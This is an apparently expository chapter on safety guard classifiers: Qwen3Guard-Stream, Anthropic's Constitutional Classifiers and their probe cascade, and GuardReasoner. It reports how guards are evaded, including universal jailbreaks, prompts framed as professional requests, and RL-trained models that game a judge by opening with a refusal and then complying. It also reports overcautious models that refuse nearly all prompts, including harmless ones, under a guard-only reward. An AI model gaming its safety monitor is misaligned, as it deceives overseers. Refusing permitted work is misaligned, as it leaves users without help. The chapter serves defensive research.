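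Qwen3Guard-Stream processes each token once. A language model computes a vector of numbers, the hidden state $h_t$, for the token at position $t$, based on that token and everything before it. Normally the model uses this vector to predict the next token. Qwen3Guard-Stream instead passes it to a classification head, a small added network:

$$x_t = \text{LayerNorm}(W_1 h_t), \qquad y_t = \text{softmax}(W_2 x_t).$$

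Training sets the matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$. LayerNorm rescales the vector to a standard size, and softmax turns the result into three probabilities, one each for safe, controversial and unsafe. Another matrix produces the harm category. The guard has one head that gives a verdict at every token of a reply, and another that gives a single verdict at the end of the user's message.

Training a model to check each token requires a label for every token, but the data had only one for each reply. To find where a harmful reply turns harmful, the team cut it off after each token in turn and had several language models continue it. Qwen3Guard-Gen then judged the completed replies. If it rated at least 85% of them unsafe or controversial, the last token before the cut became a candidate for the turning point.

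Language models sometimes continue a harmless opening in a harmful way, which would place the turning point too early. A larger model, Qwen3-235B, therefore judged only the text up to each candidate token. The first token to fail both checks marked the turning point. Tokens before it counted as safe, and that token and all later ones took the label of the whole reply.

Training is still supervised, with the classification loss averaged over all the tokens of a reply. The loss for the harm category counts only where the label is controversial or unsafe. In use, the guard flags a reply only after two consecutive tokens get a bad verdict, so a single odd word doesn't stop a harmless answer.

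### The cost of streaming in accuracy and delay

The streaming version scores about two points lower on average. The figures below use the better mode on each benchmark.

| Average F1 | Gen, 4B | Stream, 4B | Gen, 8B | Stream, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English prompts | 89.3 | 89.1 | 90.0 | 88.3 |
| English replies | 83.7 | 81.8 | 83.9 | 81.1 |
| Chinese replies | 87.3 | 84.9 | 87.1 | 85.0 |
| Prompts in 40 languages | 81.6 | 80.2 | 85.0 | 82.7 |
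| Replies in 17 languages | 78.1 | 75.5 | 77.6 | 75.8 |

The smallest model's F1 fell much further on some tests when classification heads replaced the written verdict. On prompts in 40 languages, it dropped from 74.8 to 64.4.

To measure delay, annotators marked the first sentence in which a reply became unsafe or controversial. In almost 86% of 813 replies, the guard's first flag fell within that sentence. On 569 replies that included the model's written reasoning, the guard detected the harm within 128 tokens in about 67% of cases. These results probably overstate the guard's performance a little, because the team discarded the replies on which annotators disagreed about where the harm began.

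When the guard flags a reply, a service can have the model try again instead of just cutting the reply off. Zhao and colleagues combined the 4-billion-parameter streaming guard with CARE, a system that holds back 40 tokens, deletes them if the guard flags them, and has the model reconsider and try again, up to five times. They tested it on Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, with 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts. As judged by Qwen3-235B, the share of safe replies rose from 47.5% to 85.7%, with an added wait of about 70 tokens per reply. When Qwen3-4B wrote out its reasoning first, the share rose from 43.8% to 72.0%, with a wait of about 101 tokens.

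Streaming guards can also learn to ignore the reply. Lenin and colleagues trained one with 0.8 billion parameters on 478,532 replies and tested it on pairs of replies to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe. It classified both correctly in only 13.9% of pairs. Almost 98% of the unsafe replies in its training data were harmful from the first token, so the guard could do well in training by judging the prompt alone.

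To fix this, they trained their guard a second time, on 106,043 new replies. Each safe reply was paired with an unsafe reply to the same prompt, and about half of the unsafe ones began harmlessly. Averaging the weights from before and after this round raised F1 on six benchmarks from 72.8 to 83.6 and cut false positives by 38%. The best Qwen3Guard-Stream model scored 81.0 in strict mode. However, the comparison is hard to trust because Lenin and colleagues chose what to generate partly by studying their guard's errors on those same six benchmarks. Qwen's report doesn't give the number of its unsafe replies that were harmful from the start, so it's unclear whether Qwen3Guard-Stream has the same weakness.

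*NExT-Guard* (2026) presents a streaming guard that needs no token labels and no training of its own. *PGuard* groups it with guards that take their signal from inside the general-purpose model they protect.

### Using the guard to train another model

The Qwen team also used Qwen3Guard-Gen to provide rewards for reinforcement learning. The guard's weights stayed fixed while the team trained a general-purpose model, Qwen3-4B, with a method related to GRPO. The training prompts were harmful ones from WildJailbreak, a public collection. Before training, the team generated eight replies to each prompt and dropped the prompts whose replies were all safe or all unsafe, since these would teach the model little. That left 13,700 prompts for the mode with written reasoning and 6,700 for the mode without.

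The simpler of the two rewards was 1 if the guard labelled both the reasoning and the final answer safe, and 0 otherwise. A refusal earns as much as a helpful and harmless answer under this rule, and is easier to get right. The second, hybrid reward adds a helpfulness score $w$ from a separate reward model:

$$r = \begin{cases} \min(-10,\, w) & \text{if the reasoning or the answer is unsafe} \\ \min(-5,\, w) & \text{if the answer is a refusal} \\ w & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

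If $w$ is 3, a safe answer scores 3, a refusal −5 and an unsafe answer −10. A safe answer therefore scores higher than a refusal even when the request is harmful.

| Qwen3-4B without written reasoning | Before | Guard-only reward | Hybrid reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe replies, judged by Qwen3-235B | 47.5% | 99.7% | 86.5% |
| Safe replies, judged by WildGuard | 64.7% | 100.0% | 98.1% |
| Refusals | 12.9% | 96.6% | 5.3% |
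| Wins on Arena-Hard, a test of helpfulness | 9.5% | 8.5% | 10.7% |
| GPQA, a test of scientific knowledge | 41.7% | 42.0% | 40.8% |

With the guard-only reward, the model learned to refuse nearly everything. If the refusal rate covers the whole test set, the model refused at least 135 of the 210 harmless prompts. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that models that handle images also learned to refuse harmless or ambiguous inputs when the reward was lopsided.

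The hybrid reward made the model safer and less likely to refuse. In the report's example, a user wants to stage a relative's fatal fall, supposedly for a thriller. The trained model discusses motive and suspense and leaves out the method. The model lost some general ability, mainly in the mode with written reasoning, where its GPQA score fell from 55.9% to 51.2%.

Without written reasoning, training with the hybrid reward and filtering with CARE gave almost the same safety, at 86.5% and 85.7%. With written reasoning, training did better, at 83.4% against CARE's 72.0%. Training also adds no delay once it is finished, but CARE doesn't change the model's weights.

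### When the trained model exploits the guard's errors

A model under reinforcement learning is rewarded for any reply the guard passes, including harmful ones it passes by mistake. The Qwen team was aware of this and measured safety with two other models, Qwen3-235B and WildGuard. Qwen3-235B classified 13.5% of the hybrid model's replies as unsafe and WildGuard only 1.9%, so WildGuard must have passed at least 86% of the replies that Qwen3-235B flagged. Either Qwen3-235B was too strict, or most of the remaining harm was of a kind that guards miss.

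The models involved were also closely related, so they may well have the same blind spots. A Qwen3-235B model had helped to label the guard's training data, and according to Qwen's model card, the 4-billion-parameter guard started from Qwen3-4B, the same model it was being used to train.

In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) tested for this danger. They trained two general-purpose models of 7 and 8 billion parameters with GRPO, using rewards from Jev, a commercial judge that returns the probability that a reply is harmful. They then used Qwen3Guard, only for measurement, to count the replies that it labelled unsafe but Jev had passed with high confidence.

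When the reward was Jev's probability, such replies became rarer in all 11 runs. In the main run on Llama 3.1, they fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of replies to harmful prompts. When the reward was a 1 or 0 from the same judge, they increased by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in two runs. With the 1-or-0 reward, all eight replies got the same score for 92% of the harmful prompts, so the model learned nothing from those prompts. With the probability reward, this happened for 70% to 75% of them. Qwen's guard-only reward was also 1 or 0, though the team had at least removed the prompts on which the untrained model's replies all got the same verdict.

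Lee and colleagues also used WildGuard's probability as the reward in two runs, with gpt-oss-120b, a general-purpose model, as a second judge. In one run, the replies that gpt-oss-120b judged harmful but WildGuard confidently passed rose significantly, from 0.95% to 2.01% of replies to harmful prompts. Most of the replies behind the increase began with a refusal and then gave the user what they had asked for. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such replies unsafe, so using it to check WildGuard would have missed the problem.

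Judges can also exaggerate it. Human reviewers checked 200 replies from two of the runs with Jev. They considered only 13.3% of the replies that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had labelled unsafe or controversial to be harmful. Nobody did a similar review of the WildGuard runs.

Adding a helpfulness score helped here as well. Training on Jev's probability alone made Llama 3.1 safer, but a judge preferred the original model's answers to ordinary requests at least about two thirds of the time. With the helpfulness score, the trained model won 59% and 53% of comparisons in two runs, and HarmBench attacks succeeded 1.7% and 3.3% of the time, down from 28.7% before training. The benefit was smaller for Qwen2.5, which still lost more comparisons than it won.

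### Tests on prompts from outside the public benchmarks

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guards on 1,445 prompts, of which 1,300 came from public collections and 145 were new. Most of the new prompts put a harmful request in a professional setting, such as research or business. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard had the highest overall accuracy, 85.3%, but also the largest drop, from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. Across the nine guards with separate figures for the two sets, the drop ranged from 6.5 to 57.2 percentage points.

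Accuracy is a poor basis for this comparison, because 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless but only 10 of the 145 new ones are. A guard that passes almost everything therefore appears to get worse on the new prompts even if its recall is unchanged. The recall figures below are not in the paper but are calculated from its counts. Those for the new prompts are ranges, because the paper doesn't report results for the 10 harmless prompts separately.

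| | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public | Recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | about 90% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard | 87.1% | 41.5% | about 84% | 37–44% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | about 22% | 19–27% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2, 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | about 50% | 46–53% |

The falls in recall for Qwen3Guard and WildGuard are real. Llama Guard 3's recall falls little or not at all, because it missed most of the public jailbreaks too. Young recommends IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 as the guard that generalises best, but it caught only about half of the harmful prompts in each group.

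One explanation is that the public prompts, or close copies of them, were in the guards' training data. Such overlap happens easily. *Baszta* (2026), a paper on a Polish guard, reports that 899 of the 900 rows of one public test were in the guard's training set, and excludes that test from its results. Young found no direct evidence of overlap for Qwen3Guard and says that the study's test can't prove it.

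The new prompts are also harder. In one, someone claiming to work for a vendor asks how to get access to the vendor database. Annotators agreed closely on the labels (kappa 0.89), but an honest employee could send the same message, and a guard that blocked it would annoy many people. With only 145 prompts, all from the study, the margin of error is about 8 points either way. This is far too small to explain Qwen3Guard's fall, but it makes the ranking of the guards on new prompts uncertain. A larger test would need new prompts that resemble the public ones in style, so that the two sets differ only in novelty.

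*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) evaluates a new guard partly with a stricter test. Its developers kept one set of Russian prompts and replies unused until they had finished the model, so they couldn't tune the guard to it. Such a set can still favour their guard, because they chose its contents.

Qwen3Guard also flags some harmless prompts, including 8.8% of the 510 in Young's test. *Exstill* (2026), a chip maker's paper that promotes the company's own guard, reports much higher rates on harmless prompts from public benchmarks, between 17.8% and 29.2% for gpt-oss-safeguard and two sizes of Qwen3Guard. Young's harmless prompts came mostly from ordinary conversations and were not chosen to look dangerous, which probably explains much of the difference. *Exstill* also found that the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Gen recognised harm more accurately than any other guard it tested.

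Young also found that two guards sometimes carried out the request instead of judging it. Nvidia's Nemotron guard did this in 13.6% of its responses and Granite Guardian 3.2 in 11.1%, producing material such as disinformation articles and scripts for deceiving people. Young suspects that this behaviour was left over from the chat training of the models the guards were built on. A guard like Qwen3Guard-Stream can't fail this way, because its classification heads output only probabilities.

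## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and the demands of deployment

Qwen3Guard covers many kinds of harm and lets each service decide how strict to be. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, built its Constitutional Classifiers for the much narrower purpose of stopping Claude from giving detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One failure could be catastrophic, but almost everyone who asks about chemistry or biology has an ordinary reason. The guard therefore has to stop nearly every serious attempt while refusing hardly anyone else, and it has to use little enough compute to run on all of Claude's traffic.

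Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) designed the first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers*, to prevent universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that get detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a field. They reason that a person without expert training would need correct help at every step of a long process. In their illustrative model, each of 50 steps succeeds 95% of the time with full help, and about 77% of the time with the help that their most successful tester got past the guard. The chance of completing all 50 steps falls from about 8% to about 2 in a million. Real steps aren't independent and people can retry them, so the true reduction would be smaller, but a guard can be useful without blocking every answer.

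### A constitution and the data generated from it

The constitution is a list of rules, in ordinary language, on what content is forbidden and allowed. In the version for chemical weapons, the forbidden part covers acquiring, producing and weaponising the most tightly controlled chemicals. The allowed part is much longer and includes common medications, the chemistry of baking and wastewater treatment. It also includes phishing scams and Ponzi schemes, because this guard is meant to detect only chemical weapons content. "Harmless" here means outside the guard's scope, so many of its harmless examples would count as unsafe in WildGuard's data or Aegis.

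The training data come from the constitution in five steps:

1. A model trained to be helpful but not to refuse writes prompts for every category.
2. The same model writes harmful and harmless replies to them.
3. Another model removes accidental refusals, which would otherwise carry the wrong label.
4. Augmentation multiplies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and changing the surrounding instructions, all without changing the meaning or the label.
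5. The team adds a pool of harmless prompts and replies from contractors, with no customer data.

Nobody has to annotate the text, and when the rules change, the team can generate new data and retrain.

The allowed categories were as important as the forbidden ones. Adding data generated from them made the guard over 40% more robust to attacks, even though the training set included the contractors' harmless examples with or without that data. Harmless examples help the guard catch harmful text because the team sets the threshold by how often the guard flags harmless conversations. If the guard gives ordinary chemistry questions high scores, the team has to raise the threshold, and the guard then misses more harmful text.

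Sharma and colleagues also compared starting models by training the same classifiers from three versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku: the pretrained model, one further trained to be helpful, honest and harmless, and one further trained only to be helpful. The pretrained version did best. The researchers suggest that the later training had taught the other two a broader definition of harm than the constitution's, such as treating every discussion of explosives as dangerous. The result may not apply to Qwen3Guard and the Aegis 2.0 guard, which started from chat models but cover broad harms that chat training also addresses.

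### Scoring a reply before it is finished

The first version used two classifiers. One read the user's input and gave its verdict as text, like Llama Guard. The other read only Claude's output and had an added layer that scored the reply at every token, like Qwen3Guard-Stream. Text verdicts were more accurate for both tasks, but the team accepted some loss of accuracy in the output classifier because token-by-token scores are easier to use while Claude is still writing.

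Qwen's team had located the token at which each harmful reply turned harmful. Anthropic's team had one label $y$ for the full reply, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, and trained the classifier to predict it from every partial reply. For a reply of $T$ tokens, the loss is

$$L = \lambda\, L_{\text{NTP}} + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{BCE}(y, p_t), \qquad \text{BCE}(y,p) = -y\log p - (1-y)\log(1-p).$$

Here $p_t$ is the predicted probability, after $t$ tokens, that the whole reply is harmful. BCE is binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for two-class classification. $L_{\text{NTP}}$ is the next-token loss from pretraining, which helps prevent overfitting, and $\lambda$ is the weight on $L_{\text{NTP}}$.

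At first, $p_t$ is simply the score $s_t$ from the added layer. Over the first three quarters of training, the team gradually replaces it with the highest score so far:

$$p_t = (1-\omega)\,s_t + \omega \max_{i \le t} s_i,$$

where $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1. If a harmless reply gets scores of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.3, the highest scores so far are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.8, and the loss rises from 2.07 to 3.32. The mistake at the second token now counts again at the third. This matches how the guard works in use, since a service that has stopped a reply at the second token can't take that back at the third. Using the maximum from the start would make training unstable, because only the highest-scoring token would then affect the update.

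A streaming guard can correctly flag a reply but only after the user has received harmful information. Sharma and colleagues cut off the replies to about 10,000 attacks where the output classifier stopped them, and found harmful information in 117 of the shortened texts, or 1.17% of the attacks.

### The price of the first version

Testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking an early prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, but the prototype was unusable because it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude's website. The team then expanded the allowed categories, added data and augmentations, reset the thresholds and switched to a smaller starting model. The improved version blocked 95% of a separate set of automated attacks aimed at chemical weapons questions, compared with 14% for Claude without classifiers.

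The improved guard increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations. That is only about 19 conversations, so the estimate is imprecise, and the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 0.2 to 0.55 points. The guard also added 23.7% to the cost of running Claude. Nearly all of the added cost came from processing input, because the average conversation in Anthropic's cost sample had about 19,300 tokens of input and 600 of output.

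In the team's tests, the fine-tuned classifiers blocked more attacks, refused fewer ordinary users and cost less to run than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model, prompted to do the same job. This was true whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet was given no examples, given 32 examples, or asked to reason in writing first.

People with technical questions were blocked much more often than the average of 0.38 points suggests. The classifiers blocked 3.4% of real conversations about chemistry, in addition to the 3.6% that Claude refused by itself. They flagged 1.5% of the school and university chemistry questions in the MMLU benchmark, but 26% of the graduate-level questions in GPQA. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, which suggests that the small ones weren't good enough at chemistry.

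### Why the refusal rate sets the threshold

Most guards in earlier sections were compared by F1, often at a threshold of 0.5. Anthropic's team instead sets a limit on refusals of harmless requests, then catches as many attacks as it can within that limit. For the first version, Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds for the two classifiers. They kept the pair that caught the most attacks while adding at most 0.5 percentage points of false positives on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use. They set looser limits for single questions and for harmless prompts that look dangerous.

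Their successors used a simpler rule, in which the guard may flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations. To apply it, a developer could score 10,000 of them, sort the scores and set the threshold just below the tenth highest.

An invented example shows what would go wrong with F1. A service handles 1,000,000 messages, 20 of which are harmful, and its guard can be set to one of three thresholds.

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | F1, balanced test | Harmful messages caught | Harmless messages refused | F1, live traffic |
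|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 2% | 0.96 | 19 | 20,000 | 0.002 |
| Middle | 80% | 0.1% | 0.89 | 16 | 1,000 | 0.031 |
| High | 10% | 0.0001% | 0.18 | 2 | 1 | 0.174 |

A developer who maximised F1 on the balanced test would choose the low threshold and refuse 20,000 harmless messages. If the developer could measure F1 on live traffic, maximising it would instead lead to the high threshold, which lets 18 of the 20 harmful messages through. F1 also doesn't account for how much worse it is to miss a weapons request than to refuse a chemistry student's harmless question. A company that sets a limit on refusals makes that judgement explicitly.

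The refusal rate is also easy to measure. When harm is this rare, the share of all traffic that a guard flags can be only slightly higher than its false positive rate, so the company can check that rate without labels. It has to use its own traffic, though, because the rate on a public dataset can be different. Two of Anthropic's later systems were both set to flag 0.1% of WildChat, but they refused 0.073% and 0.038% of real queries.

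### Reading the prompt and the reply together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the second version. Further testing had found attacks that got past the first version because each of its two classifiers checked only one side of the conversation. The team replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier, which checks the prompt first and then keeps checking the reply, in batches of tokens, together with the prompt.

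This required no new training method, because the existing input classifier already worked well on whole exchanges and the team used it as it was. In tests with paid outside attackers, the team counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever one approach got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The attackers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against the old pair of classifiers, and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. But the exchange classifier cost 50% more to run, because a larger model now processed the output as well as the input.

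### Checking most traffic cheaply

To reduce the cost, Cunningham and colleagues arranged two classifiers in a cascade. A cheap one reads everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a more accurate and expensive one, which makes the decision. If the first classifier costs $c_1$ per exchange, the second costs $c_2$, and the first escalates a share $e$ of the traffic, the average cost per exchange is

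$$C = c_1 + e\,c_2.$$

In the first cascade, the small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one and escalated about 10% of traffic. With $c_2 = 1$, the total compute is $0.33 + 0.10$, or 0.43, and the small classifier accounts for 77% of it. The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier. Much of that reduction came from newer models and better engineering, since the updated large classifier alone used three times less. The cascade contributed the remaining factor of about 1.8.

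A false positive from the first classifier only triggers a second check, so the team can set the first classifier's threshold low. A harmful exchange that the first classifier misses never reaches the second, so the miss is final. The first classifier therefore needs high recall but can have poor precision, and the second has to filter out the false positives.

### A probe inside the protected model

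Most of the remaining cost came from the small classifier, which had to read every exchange. Claude has already read the exchange too, and in doing so has computed a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token at each of its layers. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of these numbers and turns it into a probability:

$$z_t = W^\top \psi_t + b, \qquad p_t = \sigma(z_t).$$

Here $\psi_t$ is the vector formed by joining the activations of all layers at token $t$. Training sets only the weights $W$ and the constant $b$, and leaves Claude unchanged. Qwen3Guard-Stream's heads work similarly, but they use the activations of the guard itself, which still has to run alongside the general-purpose model.

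For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each, the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate guard model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many. But using a probe requires access to the protected model's activations, and a probe trained on one model can't simply be moved to another.

The label again covers the whole exchange, which makes it a poor target for the early tokens. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph, and only one of them later turns harmful. The ordinary loss trains the probe to predict 1 at every token of that paragraph in the harmful exchange and 0 in the other. If the probe predicts $p$ at a shared token, the two losses add up to $-\log p - \log(1-p)$, which is lowest at $p = 0.5$. The probe would therefore learn to give a harmless opening a score of 50%.

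Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to the training. The first is smoothing, which averages the logits of the last $M$ tokens:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}.$$

Anthropic averaged the probe's logits over $M = 16$ tokens. If one token has a logit of 8 and the 15 before it each have a logit of −2, the unsmoothed probe gives a 99.97% probability of harm. The average logit is −1.375, which gives 20%. One odd token can no longer stop a reply, though a run of suspicious tokens still can. In deployment, the system keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

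The second change is a loss that gives different tokens different weights:

$$L = \sum_{t=M}^{T} w_t\, \text{BCE}\bigl(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)\bigr), \qquad w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{j=M}^{T}\exp(\bar z_j/\tau)}.$$

The weights add up to 1, and the tokens that the probe finds most suspicious get most of the weight. The constant $\tau$ controls how strongly, and the team set it to 1. With just four positions, the numbers could look like this:

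| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed logit | −4 | −4 | −2 | 3 |
| Weight | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.992 |
| Loss if the exchange is harmful | 4.02 | 4.02 | 2.13 | 0.05 |
| Loss if the exchange is harmless | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 3.05 |

If the exchange is harmful, the plain average of the four losses is 2.55, nearly all of it from the opening, where the probe correctly gave low scores. The weighted loss is only 0.07, so training does not push the opening's scores up. If the exchange is harmless, position 4 is a false alarm, and the weighted loss is 3.02, compared with a plain average of 0.80. The higher loss suits a streaming guard, because one false alarm is enough to stop the reply. Since the weights always add up to 1, some part of a harmful exchange has to score high for the loss to be low.

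The team tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers whose work was not used in training. Smoothing and weighting each reduced the share of successful attacks, and the two together worked best. They also beat the first version's method of using the highest score so far. Using fewer of Claude's layers gave worse results. With all of them, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded, which was better than the small classifier in the first cascade and nearly as good as the large one. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests, which is a reason not to give it the final decision.

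Averaging the logits of the probe and the large classifier worked better than using either alone, and better than combining the large and small classifiers. The probe's scores were also less correlated with the large classifier's than the small classifier's were. All three were trained on the same kind of data, so the probe's errors probably differ because it uses Claude's own activations. Guards that share training data can evidently still complement each other if they work from different inputs.

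### The final system

In the production version, the probe checks every exchange and escalates the suspicious ones to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score combines both logits:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

If the probe's logit is 2 and the classifier's is −3, the result is −0.25, so the classifier can overrule a moderately suspicious probe.

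The team ran the system for a month on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a shadow deployment, in which a guard classifies exchanges but doesn't act on the results. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system flagged 0.05%. Out of a million exchanges, about 55,000 would get a second check and about 500 would be refused, fewer than one in a hundred of those escalated. Because the probe uses almost no compute, the compute formula gives about 0.055, an eighth of the first cascade's 0.43, which matches the saving the team reports.

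| System | Compute (previous generation = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation, two separate classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system uses 3.5% of the compute that the previous guard used. Anthropic says it adds roughly 1% to the compute for Claude Opus 4 traffic.

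Anthropic also describes the 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system, using the 0.38% from 2025 as the baseline. The 0.38% was an increase in refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, under a constitution for chemical weapons. The 0.073% in the table is the refusal rate of a later implementation of the same two-classifier design, measured on production traffic with a constitution that also covered biological, nuclear and radiological weapons. Compared with that rate, refusals fell by about a third. The two intermediate systems had refusal rates below 0.05%, so the probe saved a great deal of compute but didn't reduce refusals.

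The security result is encouraging but less certain than it looks in the table. With only one vulnerability found, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand attempts, a range that includes the previous generation's rate of 0.019. The campaigns also differed in their rewards, some of their questions and the Claude model under attack. There is better evidence that reading whole exchanges helps, because the three systems that did so had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the previous generation's rate. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, although nobody in the programme had.

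### What happens after a flag

In both papers, a flag leads to a refusal or stops the reply. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, instead passes most flagged requests to a less capable model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) and tells the user. Its classifiers, which Anthropic calls an extension of its earlier ones, cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model by training another one on its outputs.

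A user whose request is wrongly flagged now gets a somewhat weaker answer instead of no answer, so the company can tolerate flagging far more. Flags affected just under 5% of Fable 5's sessions at launch. This isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% in the table, because a session can contain many exchanges, but the gap is too large for that alone to explain. The main reason is that Anthropic chose to block almost all biology at first, as its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains. The company included requests that were very likely harmless as a safety margin, because it preferred releasing early with broad classifiers to waiting weeks or months.

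Such breadth can lower a model's scores in outside tests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that safeguards reduced Fable 5's accuracy on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond from 93.18% to 55.56%. On a test of longer tasks, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks Fable 5 handled itself and 17.6% for those handed to Opus 4.8. The two groups contained different tasks, so not all of that gap comes from the weaker model.

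In August, Anthropic applied the process from the 2025 paper to a live product. It rewrote the biology constitution with more detailed exceptions for harmless uses, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, switches to the weaker model over biology fell by about 85%, partly because the classifier allowed more and partly because it made fewer mistakes. In cybersecurity, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives, also partly because the model is now allowed to look for software flaws, though still not to write code that exploits them.

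Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes the arrangement from the user's side. The classifiers can act before the reply starts or partway through it. The weaker model's answer is labelled, and that model stays selected for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. Users can turn off automatic switching, and a flag then pauses the conversation instead. Developers using Claude's API get a substitute answer only if they set one up. The classifiers also check files, search results and anything else the model reads, so text the user didn't type can trigger a flag.

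According to Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026), Fable 5 launched with hidden restrictions on some requests about developing language models, which could change Claude's answers without explanation. Anthropic withdrew them soon after launch, on 10 June, called the secrecy a mistake and replaced them with visible blocks or switches. Hidden restrictions make false positives hard to find, because users can't report a flag they don't know about.

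The current model, Fable 5.2, still works this way. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 answers flagged cybersecurity requests and Opus 5 answers flagged biology requests, and that early tests showed about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1. Organisations doing approved security or biomedical work can apply for Mythos 5.2 instead. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that both are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Because the safeguards are separate from the model, Anthropic can offer the same weights to two groups of customers under different rules.

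## GuardReasoner and the addition of preference optimisation

Llama Guard, WildGuard, Shieldstral, Qwen3Guard and Anthropic's classifiers all learned their verdicts from labelled examples, with no preference stage for those verdicts. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) included one in GuardReasoner, a guard that writes out its reasoning before the verdict. After SFT, they trained it further with DPO on pairs of its own right and wrong outputs. The written reasoning matters because DPO adds little to a guard that only answers "safe" or "unsafe".

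### Why DPO adds little to a one-token verdict

Suppose a guard has two possible verdicts, and let $z$ be the log-odds of the correct one, which is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of the wrong one. The correct verdict then has probability $\sigma(z)$, and the SFT loss is $-\log\sigma(z)$.

For DPO, the correct verdict $c$ is the preferred output and the wrong verdict $w$ is the rejected one. If $z_{\text{ref}}$ is the log-odds under the reference model, the quantity inside the DPO loss simplifies to

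$$\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(c \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(c \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{p_\theta(w \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(w \mid x)} = \beta\,(z - z_{\text{ref}}),$$

so the two losses are

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\log\sigma(z), \qquad L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\bigl(\beta(z - z_{\text{ref}})\bigr).$$

Supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation both use only the label, because with two possible verdicts, the rejected verdict is whichever isn't the label. If $\beta = 1$ and the reference model gives each verdict a probability of 50%, so that $z_{\text{ref}} = 0$, their losses are identical.

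In other cases they differ in how hard each example pushes $z$ upwards. That push is the size of the loss's slope, which is $\sigma(-z)$ for SFT and $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta(z - z_{\text{ref}}))$ for DPO. DPO starts from the reference model, where $z = z_{\text{ref}}$, so its first push is always $\beta/2$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the first pushes for a confident right answer and a confident wrong one are:

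| Log-odds at the start | Probability of the correct verdict | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| −3 | 5% | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Further SFT would give the mistake about 20 times as much weight as the right answer, while DPO initially gives both the same weight. DPO gives more weight to pairs that the model ranks wrongly, but it measures the ranking relative to the reference model, so every pair has the same weight at the start.

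DPO on bare labels would also harm calibration. If 90% of the labels for a kind of text are "unsafe", the SFT loss is lowest when the guard gives "unsafe" a probability of 90%, which is a log-odds $z$ of 2.2. The DPO loss is lowest when $\beta(z - z_{\text{ref}})$ equals 2.2. With $\beta = 0.1$, that puts the log-odds 22 above the reference, where the guard is practically certain. Training would normally stop well before that point, but it moves the log-odds in that direction.

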